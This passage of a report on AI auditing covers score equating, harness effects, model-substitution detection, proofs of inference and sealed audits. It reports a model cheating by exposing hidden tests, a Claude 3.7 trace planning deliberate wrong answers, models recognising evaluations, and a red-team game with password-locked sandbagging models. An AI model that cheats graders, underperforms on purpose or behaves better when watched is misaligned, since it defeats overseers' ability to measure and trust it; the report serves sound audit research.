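Noise in test scores also limits when one form can stand in for another. The psychometrician Frederic Lord argued in 1980 that equating succeeds only if it is a matter of indifference to every test-taker which form they get. According to Brennan's *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating* (2010), this means that people of the same true ability must have the same distribution of scores on one form as of converted scores on the other. Lord showed that imperfect tests can't meet this requirement unless the forms are indistinguishable, which makes equating unnecessary. The Center for Assessment's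 *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) therefore calls indifference a tenet rather than a requirement.

A weaker version is more useful in practice. If $e(X)$ is the converted score and $\tau$ is true ability, it requires only that the mean and the variance match at every level of ability:

$$\mathbb{E}[e(X)\mid\tau] = \mathbb{E}[Y\mid\tau], \qquad \mathrm{Var}[e(X)\mid\tau] = \mathrm{Var}[Y\mid\tau]$$

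Brennan shows that linear equating of observed scores achieves both if the two forms are equally reliable and the noise is the same size at every level of ability.

If an auditor matches two configurations on average score but not on noise, a developer can still gain by choosing between them. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and the two configurations are equally difficult, but scores have a standard deviation of 5 on the first and 10 on the second. A model averaging 70 passes 84 per cent of the time on the first and 69 per cent on the second. A model averaging 60 passes 16 per cent of the time on the first and 31 per cent on the second. A developer that expects to fail therefore has an incentive to ask for the noisier test, such as one with fewer items. This is another reason for the auditor to fix the sample size in advance.

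### Equating tests for AI models

To equate two forms of an exam, an exam board needs data that separate the forms' difficulty from the test-takers' ability. It can give both forms to the same people, but this doubles the testing time and lets fatigue or practice distort the results. AI models don't get tired, and an auditor can clear a model's memory between tests. But an auditor who can run the audited model on both forms may as well average the two scores rather than equate them.

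Equating is more useful when developers have seen the old items and the auditor needs new ones. The auditor could run a fixed group of reference models on both sets of items, preferably on its own computers, and use their scores to estimate the conversion between the two sets. With only a few reference models, the estimate will be noisy. If they are much weaker than the audited model, the difference in difficulty between the sets may not be the same for it.

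Exam boards often repeat some questions on both forms instead. In Kolen's example, one group averages 72 on the first form and gets 65 per cent of the shared questions right, while another averages 77 on the second form and gets 75 per cent of them right. The second group looks 10 points better on the shared questions but is only 5 points ahead overall, which suggests that its form was harder. (Kolen warns that this reasoning is much simpler than real equating.)

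This design would be easy to game in an AI audit because developers may have already seen the shared questions. Suppose the two forms are equally difficult and the new models are no better than the old ones, but their developers have trained them on the shared questions. The new models get 75 per cent of those right instead of 65. By the same reasoning, the auditor would conclude that the new form is 10 points harder and raise every score on it by 10 points, so training on the 20 shared questions would also improve the results on all the others.

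If an auditor avoided all this by grading models relative to others tested at the same time, a developer could gain an advantage by submitting its model in a month when its strongest competitors weren't being tested. Kolen points out that test-takers graded this way do best to sit the exam with a weak group.

Errors also build up when an auditor equates each new form to the one before. If each conversion has an independent standard error of 1 point, the combined standard error after 12 quarterly conversions is about 3.5 points. An unlucky draw affects one developer, but Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) warn in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* that a faulty conversion can affect every test-taker. Kolen says the error is sometimes so large that it is better not to equate.

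### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September 2026 the organisation ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that players must work out without instructions. It used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve its models' hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. The headline scores were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

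These two figures also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table gives the scores at each level from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the gap between them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
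| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

No constant adjustment converts one column into the other, and the linear formula doesn't work either. When it is fitted to these six pairs, each point in the Provider Adapter corresponds to about 17 points in the Standard harness, because the adapter scores are all close to the maximum. For low effort, the formula predicts a Standard score of 39 per cent, more than twice the real one.

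ARC Prize uses its harnesses to measure different properties. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with its provider's own features. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run code, and the model built maze solvers and planning tools. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

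OpenAI had already argued that evaluators should use the settings it uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

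OpenAI ran that experiment itself and had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion. OpenAI's argument is sound for finding out what customers will get, but weaker for comparing developers, because a difference between two models' scores could come from their harnesses.

Readers can easily confuse the two. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but only the second figure came from the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. When both models are tested in the Standard harness, Astra's lead falls from 92 points to 55.

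### GPT-5.6 Sol under three scoring rules

The grading rule is also part of the test configuration, and it can matter as much as the harness. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

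The model often cheated. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts raises the estimate to 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer notes that the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule, but it would be far ahead of both if cheating counted as success.

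Counting cheating as failure measures whether the model can do the task within the rules, while counting it as success measures whether the model can get a passing result by any means. People may reasonably care about either. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval becomes so wide.

METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats, so two auditors with the same tasks and grading rule could still get different results. It concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That evidence included benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, which also had the right to approve METR's post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

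### Rankings that change while the answers stay the same

METR's case involves one unusual model. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) looked for similar effects across many language-processing systems, most of them much smaller than a modern chatbot. They kept each system's answers fixed and changed only the scoring. They use the term "evaluation contract" for the combination of scoring formula, answer key, decision threshold, output format and prompt language, which is part of what this report calls the test configuration.

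In the researchers' main set of 57 checks on pairs of systems, changing one part of the contract reversed the ranking 13 times. Ten of these reversals came from switching between a fixed decision threshold and each system's usual one, so they are closer to one repeated finding than to ten separate ones. The researchers registered their plan on October 3, 2026, but they class the count of reversals as exploratory and logged 147 amendments to the project.

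In a simpler and more convincing comparison, the researchers used a corrected answer key to rescore the published answers of 45 systems on a test of finding relationships in text. The correction reversed the order of 88 of the 990 pairs of systems, and 40 of those pairs had almost equal scores.

Close contests are where one should expect reversals. If system A leads B by $\delta$ under one configuration, and switching to another moves their scores by $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, the ranking can't reverse as long as

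$$|\delta| > |\Delta_A| + |\Delta_B|$$

If system A leads system B by 6 points and changing the test configuration moves neither score by more than 2, A stays ahead. An auditor could use this rule to decide which results need checking under a second configuration, using past models to estimate how far scores tend to move. A pass mark is fixed, so a pass should hold if the model's margin above the mark is larger than the likely change in its score.

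Some changes to a test affect every system in much the same way, while others affect some systems much more than others. With stricter tests of computer code, the best of three coding models fell from 0.835 to 0.768 on one benchmark but remained in first place. Changing the required output format had a much larger effect, shifting the share of problems solved at the first attempt by up to 84 percentage points. In a separate text task, changing the language of the instructions roughly halved the rate of invalid answers from Mistral-7B in its worst case but made little difference to Qwen-7B. Equating can't correct for an effect like that because no single conversion is right for both models.

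Lu and colleagues also prove that renaming the categories in both the answers and the answer key cannot alter a score such as accuracy, which depends only on whether the two match. Few of the changes that auditors care about are guaranteed to leave scores unchanged.

### Choosing a remedy

Equating works if one configuration is harder than another by about the same amount for every model. If different configurations suit different models, as the Mistral and Qwen results suggest, averaging is safer because it needs no assumption about why the scores differ. The auditor still has to choose which configurations to average. Lu and colleagues treat their list of configurations as fixed, so their averages apply only to that list. An auditor who draws configurations at random from a larger pool can generalise to that pool, but not to harnesses outside it.

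Lu and colleagues average each system's results over several scoring methods and declare a tie when the remaining difference could be due to chance. On two sets of machine translations, this produced a tie for all 14 pairs of systems whose order depended on the scoring method. But an audit run this way would often end without a verdict. In 66 per cent of the ties on one set and 88 per cent on the other, at least one scoring method had found a clear difference. Their procedure also missed about a quarter of the reversals in order on new translation data, and 10 of the 13 in the main set of checks.

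An average can also hide a serious weakness. A chatbot that scores 75 in nine configurations and 25 in the tenth averages 70 and passes comfortably. An auditor who averages scores can guard against this by also setting a minimum for each configuration.

If the auditor knows which features of a configuration matter, it helps to group configurations by those features and draw a fixed number from each group. The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 and code tests suggests starting with the harness and the output format. This stratified draw stops a developer from gambling that every configuration will come from the easy group. It doesn't account for features the auditor has overlooked, so the draw within each group should still be random.

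When configurations measure different properties, the auditor should report them separately. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels results by harness, so readers can see both how a model compares under shared conditions and how it performs with its developer's own features. A developer that considers the shared harness clumsy still gets its preferred figure published, and a rival without its own harness isn't misrepresented. But if an audit has a pass mark, the auditor has to specify beforehand which figure counts, because otherwise the developer will quote whichever one passes.

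### Average-case and worst-case configurations

An average across harnesses describes ordinary use, but it is the wrong summary of a dangerous ability, which needs worst-case testing. If a model completes a dangerous task 80 per cent of the time in one harness and 5 per cent of the time in nine others, its average is 12.5 per cent, which doesn't match its rate in any of the ten.

The auditor therefore wants the highest score it can get, and a weaker configuration can't substitute for a stronger one. Success in a weak configuration shows that the model has the ability, but failure shows very little. Astra scored 17.5 per cent in the Standard harness at low effort, which gave no indication that the same model could reach 98 per cent. Equating can't correct for this, because two models that fail every task in a weak harness get the same score, even if one would succeed 5 per cent of the time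 in a strong harness and the other 90 per cent.

The strongest configuration isn't always obvious, so the auditor has to try several and keep the best. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. An auditor who assumed that more reasoning always helps would have picked the weaker of the two. The best of several noisy scores is somewhat too high on average, as with the leaderboard variants, but here the error is on the side of caution, and rerunning the winning configuration on new items corrects it.

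Cheating also counts differently when auditors are testing for dangerous capabilities. If a model gets a passing score on a hacking task by breaking into the scoring system, it has not done the task as set, but it has shown that it can break into a system. An auditor who records only a failure would understate what the model can do.

A developer that benefits from a weak harness in tests for dangerous abilities still wants a strong one in tests it will advertise. If it publishes scores obtained with particular settings, or says that those settings best match real use, an auditor can make them the minimum for its own tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI has already supplied the kind of setup information this rule would need, by giving METR a guide to setting up the Codex harness as part of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

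## Whether the system under audit is the system in use

Even with the right test configuration, an auditor's results may not show how the system behaves in use. The developer may connect the auditor to a different model from the one customers use, much as Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena. Or the model may be the same one but behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. An auditor can expose a swap by comparing the audited model with the public one, but this comparison doesn't help in the second case because both are the same model.

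### Why one interface is not enough

Large platforms often give auditors a different interface from the one the public uses. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, proves that an auditor who sees only this interface can't detect whether the platform has substituted another system that passes the test.

The proof is short. Suppose the auditor sends 400 questions. If some set of answers would pass, a dishonest developer can send those answers, and they look exactly like the answers of an honest developer whose system complies. If no set of answers would pass, every developer fails and the test is useless. Sending more questions doesn't change this. (Canaries escape the problem because the auditor already knows how the public system answers them.)

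Auditors can compare the answers they are given with a second source that the developer can't tailor to the audit, most obviously the public product. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one that the official interface alone would not have revealed.

The two sources rarely match perfectly. In one example, a hiring tool's audit interface has a field for gender, while the public form has only a first name. An auditor who guesses gender from French first names is right 94.2 per cent of the time, so even an honest developer's records will mismatch in 5.8 per cent of cases. If the auditor matches records correctly with probability $p$, and the developer alters a share $\gamma$ of its answers, the mismatch rate becomes

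$$\gamma p + (1-\gamma)(1-p)$$

If the developer alters 32 per cent of its answers, the mismatch rate rises to 34 per cent, and the auditor would expect about 43 mismatches in 127 comparisons instead of seven. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report a 70 per cent chance of detection for this case, but detection is almost certain under their own formula, so the published figure is hard to interpret. They simulated both interfaces instead of testing a real platform.

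The auditor must estimate $p$, the share of honest records that mismatch, without the developer's help. If the developer can persuade the auditor that this share is 34 per cent, the auditor will mistake the mismatches caused by manipulation for expected noise. The auditor must also query the public product through ordinary accounts. Otherwise, the developer can recognise the auditor's queries and use the substitute to answer those too.

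### Comparing two chatbots by their answers

Chatbots seldom answer a question in the same words twice, so an auditor can't show that a provider has swapped models just by finding answers that differ from the claimed model's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead ranks each answer among many answers from a trusted copy of the claimed model. If all the answers come from the same model, every rank is equally likely. The paper recommends prompts that resemble ordinary traffic so that the provider can't single them out.

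A harder case is a provider that answers only some requests with a cheaper model. Honest providers also differ in their settings, such as how much randomness they allow, so an unusual answer may be innocent. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. The auditor runs its own copy of the claimed model over each answer and measures how improbable the copy finds the words. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the score is

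$$z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}(s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ is the surprise the model expects there, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. The auditor adjusts the copy's randomness setting until the scores centre on zero, which absorbs differences that affect all the answers. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than honest settings would plausibly produce, it flags the provider.

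The researchers tested 26 honest services that offered one of two open models. They also simulated dishonest services by replacing 10 per cent of the answers with those of a related model. Each audit used 200 requests.

| Claimed model | Settings | Highest false alarm rate | Detection of 10% substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Fixed, short answers | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Provider's defaults, longer answers | 0.2% | 69% |
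| Gemma-4-31B | Fixed, short answers | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Provider's defaults, longer answers | 6.9% | 100% |

One audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The rank-based test detected nothing in the same comparison, although the researchers had adapted it to their set-up. But their own method never detected 10 per cent substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from the developer's own platform with default settings.

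A developer that swaps the model for an audit would probably replace every answer, which should be easier to detect than replacing only some. But *API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights, and few developers of closed models give those to auditors. It also treats an added system prompt as a legitimate difference. A developer might therefore pass after giving only the auditor's version a more cautious system prompt, even though that prompt could change the result of a test of refusals.

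### Digests and zero-knowledge proofs

Even if a developer publishes a hash of the model's files, an auditor who only receives answers over the internet can't tell whether those files produced them. A secure enclave addresses this by providing a signed report on the software it is running. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that the answers came from those files, and it needs no special hardware.

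The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that running the model with those weights on the question gives that answer. Software makes the proof by turning the model's calculation into a huge set of equations. The auditor can check at a few random points that all the equations hold, without repeating the calculation or learning the weights.

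Proofs are still slow to make, but much faster than before. *Sable* (2026) compares several systems by proving time per parameter per token. The table converts these figures to seconds per billion parameters per thousand tokens.

| System | Model | Seconds per billion parameters and thousand tokens | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | Yes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.48 to 0.75 | No |
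| FlashProve | A much larger mixture of experts | 0.56, counting only active parameters | Yes |

A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token. Part of the improvement since zkLLM comes from faster graphics processors. Without a graphics processor, proofs remain slow even for tiny models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens on an ordinary processor takes 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger one. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work into a separate proof for each part of a layer, which keeps each proof under 4 kilobytes. The step in which a model relates each word to the others is still the bottleneck.

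At these rates an audit is practical. Proving 400 replies of 500 tokens each would take *Sable* about an hour for the 32-billion-parameter model, and zkLLM about 22 hours for the much smaller Llama model. However, proofs of the audit answers alone don't show what customers get. The auditor should also collect public answers through ordinary accounts and later ask for proofs of a few chosen at random, which a developer couldn't produce if it had served the public a different model.

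A faster method checks only part of each calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to all the model's intermediate values and then reveals those along one path through the network for the auditor to check. The developer also has to reveal the weights along that path. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof.

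These methods can show that the audited product is the public one only if the commitment also covers the system prompt, filters and tools. The Llama, Qwen and GPT-2 models in these demonstrations are open and far from the most capable, so the developers whose weights most need hiding have yet to show that they could use such proofs.

### When the model changes after the audit

A matching digest is valid only until the next update. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a certificate that states a failure rate, a level of confidence, the uses it covers and an expiry date. A digest would fix the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits. If any of these changed, the certificate expired or monitoring raised an alarm, the developer would have to switch to a stated fallback, such as human staff, until the system passed a new audit.

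The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", but deVadoss notes that the Act sets no expiry date or level of confidence. Under his proposal, any change to the configuration would count as substantial. This rule is clear but very strict, since correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would void the certificate. A regulator could allow a short retest after small changes, but someone would have to decide which changes are small.

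Frequent audits also give a poor system more chances to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated 24 successive audits of 400 items each, with a failure limit of 5 per cent. In each audit, the system had a 70 per cent chance of failing on only 2 per cent of items. Otherwise it failed on exactly 5 per cent and should not have passed. He compared three rules for limiting the chance that an audit passes a bad system.

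| Rule | At least one wrong pass in 24 audits | Share of good versions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a 5% chance of error every time | 23% | 94% |
| Halve the allowance at each audit | 1% | 21% |
| Spend the allowance on audits and earn some back with each pass | 34% | 92% |

Repeatedly halving the allowance soon makes the test impossible to pass. deVadoss rejects a constant 5 per cent because it gives no guarantee over a long series, whereas the earn-back rule limits the share of passes that are wrong. But in his simulation, the constant rule produced fewer wrong passes and let through slightly more good versions. A regulator might reasonably keep the constant rule and limit the number of attempts.

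Monitoring between audits catches large changes faster than moderate ones. When the simulated failure rate jumped from 2 to 20 per cent, the monitor raised an alarm after 55 requests on average. When the rate rose to 8 per cent, more than half of the runs had no alarm in the 1,000 requests that followed the change.

A developer could also try to prove how it produced the new version. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) makes zero-knowledge proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion parameters, and takes 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge on the largest model. Such a proof covers only the training, so the auditor would still have to test whether the new version is safe.

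### When the same model behaves differently in a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted slow copiers, so they measured each organism's copying rate in particular episodes. The organisms, which had no intentions, evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else.

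The remedy depends on why the system behaves differently under audit. If a developer gives the auditor a substitute model, the auditor can compare interfaces or demand proof that the audited model is the one in use, and a regulator can punish the developer. If the model has learned to recognise tests, the weights are the same in both places, so that proof would be valid and wouldn't reveal the problem. The developer may be as badly misled as the auditor, and needs to change the training or the test.

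Passing tests is weaker evidence that a system is sound if the system can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose an auditor thinks a coding assistant is equally likely to be sound or to sabotage 1 per cent of its tasks. Kovařík and colleagues calculate that if the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is a saboteur falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a saboteur would recognise nine in ten tests and behave well in those, the chance is still about 27 per cent. If it would recognise every test and behave well in all of them, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

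### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The researchers showed 12 language models the records of 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about every record, such as whether it came from a test or from a live product. The researchers chose the questions that worked best for each model, because a fixed set made some models look less aware than they were.

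The models' AUROC, here the chance of rating a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83. Each was the best of its developer's models in the study, which suggests that models are getting better at telling test records from real ones. All three companies have since announced newer models.

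An AUROC of 0.89 measures how well a model tells tests from real use when asked directly, not the share of tests it recognises as they happen. A model busy with a task may never consider the question, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, which assumes that the models answered honestly. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. The scores also depend on which model wrote the replies. All the models tended to judge conversations with Claude models as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models, and the identity of the replying model explained 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

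The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to test awareness changed how safely the models behaved. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. Another study found that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. A high score for test awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a good test result, but not evidence that the model behaves worse in use.

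Recognizing a test can even lead a model to drop a bad plan. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7 in a test whose documents said that a high score in biology would prevent its release. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that the situation looked like a test of ethics and submitted the right ones. The auditor sees a good result but can't tell what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

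*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator withheld its alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### An auditing game on deliberate underperformance

A model being tested for dangerous abilities might hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic.

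A "red team" prepared five models, and a "blue team" had to find the ones that underperformed. The red team made a model underperform by training it to do badly unless its input contained a secret password, which let a referee verify that the model still had the ability. The red team also gave some models odd habits to cause false alarms. The blue team had the weights of all five models and a small trusted model for comparison, but didn't know how the red team had trained the five.

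The blue team had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could not train the models, and 80 more in the second, when it could. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be underperforming.

| Model | What the red team did | Underperforming? | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained a large model to imitate a much smaller one | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
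| Oak | Did the same, but only for hacking tasks, and added double negatives | Yes, on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Added double negatives and repeated answer options | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Made it switch languages while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Padded a small model to look large | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first, it wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. (The rules required at least 90 per cent certainty to count as catching a model, so the blue team may have exaggerated its confidence.)

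Reading transcripts failed because Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes as a genuinely weak model. An automated reviewer flagged Baobab's output as deliberate nonsense. Changing the prompts also misled the team because irrelevant ones, including Bible verses, sometimes improved the scores of models that weren't hiding anything.

Probes for signs of deception in the models' internal activity did better. They gave consistently high readings for Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust the readings enough to act on them. The probes in earlier lie-detection experiments by Goyal and colleagues had a similar weakness, since they did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

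Training worked best. The blue team took one example of a stronger model solving a task, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and retested it. This restored all of Cedar's hidden performance. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking tasks. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

This training also improved some models that weren't hiding anything. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. The trusted model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Oak's gain overstated what it had been hiding, since the password raised its score by only 13 points. Training on one example can evidently give a model new abilities as well as reveal hidden ones.

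False alarms matter if the auditor wants to accuse a model or its developer of deception, but much less if the auditor wants to know how dangerous the model could be. Someone who stole the weights could train the model in the same way, so the auditor can report the higher score without deciding why it rose. Taylor and colleagues also recommend training to remove underperformance rather than relying on detection.

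However, the auditor must be able to train the model, which ordinary access doesn't allow, and must have a correct example of the specific task in question. Training on a different task helped with Cedar but not with a model that underperformed selectively. For the most capable models, no stronger model exists to supply the example, so an expert would have to write it.

The experiment is closer to the case of a dishonest developer than to that of a model that underperforms of its own accord, because people trained the models to underperform. Underperformance trained in this way could be harder to detect than an accidental habit, since the model never has to reason about it in writing. It may also be easier to remove than behaviour that serves a model's own goals. The main game included two underperforming models, both built from the same Llama model, so nobody can estimate a general detection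 rate from it.

### A sealed audit of live traffic

Auditors can avoid the recognition problem by using requests from real users. The sealed audit that deVadoss proposes draws its sample from traffic the system would have handled anyway.

1. The auditor picks $n$ of the next $N$ requests at random, by their position in the queue, and publishes a commitment to the list.
2. The system answers all $N$ requests as usual.
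3. An independent grader judges the answers to the sampled requests.
4. The auditor reveals the list, and anyone can check it against the commitment.

Nothing distinguishes a sampled request from any other, so neither the developer nor the model can treat it differently. The commitment stops the auditor from choosing requests after seeing the answers. The share of failures in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in use, at least for the period the audit covers.

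For comparison, suppose the auditor writes its own test items. Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $d$ the share of items that the system recognises, and $\varepsilon$ the proportion by which recognition reduces failures. The auditor then measures a failure rate of $p(1-d\varepsilon)$. If the rules allow up to $k^*$ failures, the system passes with probability

$$P\big[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\; p(1-d\varepsilon)) \le k^*\big]$$

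where $\mathrm{Bin}(n, r)$ is the number of failures in $n$ independent trials that each fail with probability $r$.

Suppose a chatbot fails on 6 per cent of requests, the limit is 5 per cent, and the auditor grades 300 answers. To be 95 per cent confident that a passing system is below the limit, the auditor can allow at most eight failures. (A system that fails exactly 5 per cent of the time would have eight or fewer with probability 3.4 per cent, but nine or fewer with probability 6.5 per cent.) If the chatbot recognises 80 per cent of the test items and fails 75 per cent less often on those, the measured rate is

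$$0.06 \times (1 - 0.8 \times 0.75) = 0.024$$

The chatbot would then pass about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.6 per cent in a sealed audit. The table gives the results for other levels of recognition.

| Test items recognised | Measured failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a sealed audit | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 4.2% | 11% |
| 60% | 3.3% | 34% |
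| 80% | 2.4% | 70% |
| All | 1.5% | 96% |

These results depend as much on $\varepsilon$ as on $d$. If recognition has little effect on behaviour, as Knecht and colleagues found, an ordinary test is nearly as good. The sealed audit is useful because the auditor doesn't need to know either number. But a chatbot with a true failure rate of 3 per cent, well within the limit, would pass a sealed audit of 300 answers slightly less than half the time, so the auditor would need a larger sample to pass it reliably.

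The same sample can also expose a lenient auditor. If an evaluator has certified a failure rate of $\hat r$, a regulator can score the evaluator by the squared difference between $\hat r$ and each sampled outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (\hat r - p)^2$$

A lower score is better, and an evaluator gets the lowest score by reporting the true rate. An evaluator that habitually flatters its clients would score worse over many audits.

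### Declaring what the system is for

An auditor can't sample live traffic before a product launches, so it has to assume a mix of uses, and a wrong assumption can invalidate the result. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data from California to predict who earns more than $50,000, then used the populations of other states to measure the gap between its predictions for men and women. The true gap was 1 percentage point, but the estimates were off by 13 points on average. With a tolerance of 20 points, an auditor that used any of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, would have reached the wrong verdict.

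One proposal is for the developer to supply the data, after adding noise or generating artificial records to protect its users' privacy. This gives the auditor the right mix of data if the developer is honest, but a dishonest developer could supply a mix that favours its system.

deVadoss would let the developer declare the mix and later penalise it if real use turns out differently. An app store, cloud company or payment system would observe what customers actually do. If the developer has declared that a share $\hat q_j$ of requests will be of type $j$, the penalty for an actual request of type $c$ is $\lambda$ times

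$$S(\hat q, c) = \sum_j \big(\hat q_j - \mathbf{1}[c=j]\big)^2$$

where $\mathbf{1}[c=j]$ is 1 if the request is of type $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the developer pays the average over all observed requests. The expected value of $S$ is lowest when the declared shares equal the true ones, $q^*_j$, and a false declaration raises it by $\sum_j(\hat q_j - q^*_j)^2$.

Suppose a chatbot fails on 1 per cent of homework questions and 12 per cent of medical ones, and customers ask equal numbers of each. Its true failure rate is 6.5 per cent. If the developer declares that 90 per cent of the questions are homework, the auditor will measure about 2.1 per cent, and with 300 items the chatbot will pass about 82 per cent of the time instead of almost never. The false declaration adds $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$ to the average score. Lying no longer benefits the developer once $\lambda$ exceeds about two and a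 half times the value of the certificate.

No finite penalty makes developers perfectly truthful. A tiny distortion improves the chance of passing in proportion to its size, while the penalty grows with the square of the distortion, so the smallest lies still pay. But the penalty limits how much they can hide. With $C$ types of use, a certificate worth $V$, and failure rates between $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$, the true failure rate exceeds the declared one by at most

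$$\frac{1}{2}(p_{\max}-p_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{CV}{\lambda}}$$

For the chatbot, a penalty weight of ten times the certificate's value limits the hidden excess to about 2.5 percentage points. In deVadoss's simulations with eight types of use, systems that should have failed obtained a certificate 46 per cent of the time without a penalty. With the tenfold weight, they obtained one 0.2 per cent of the time, no more often than when declarations were honest.

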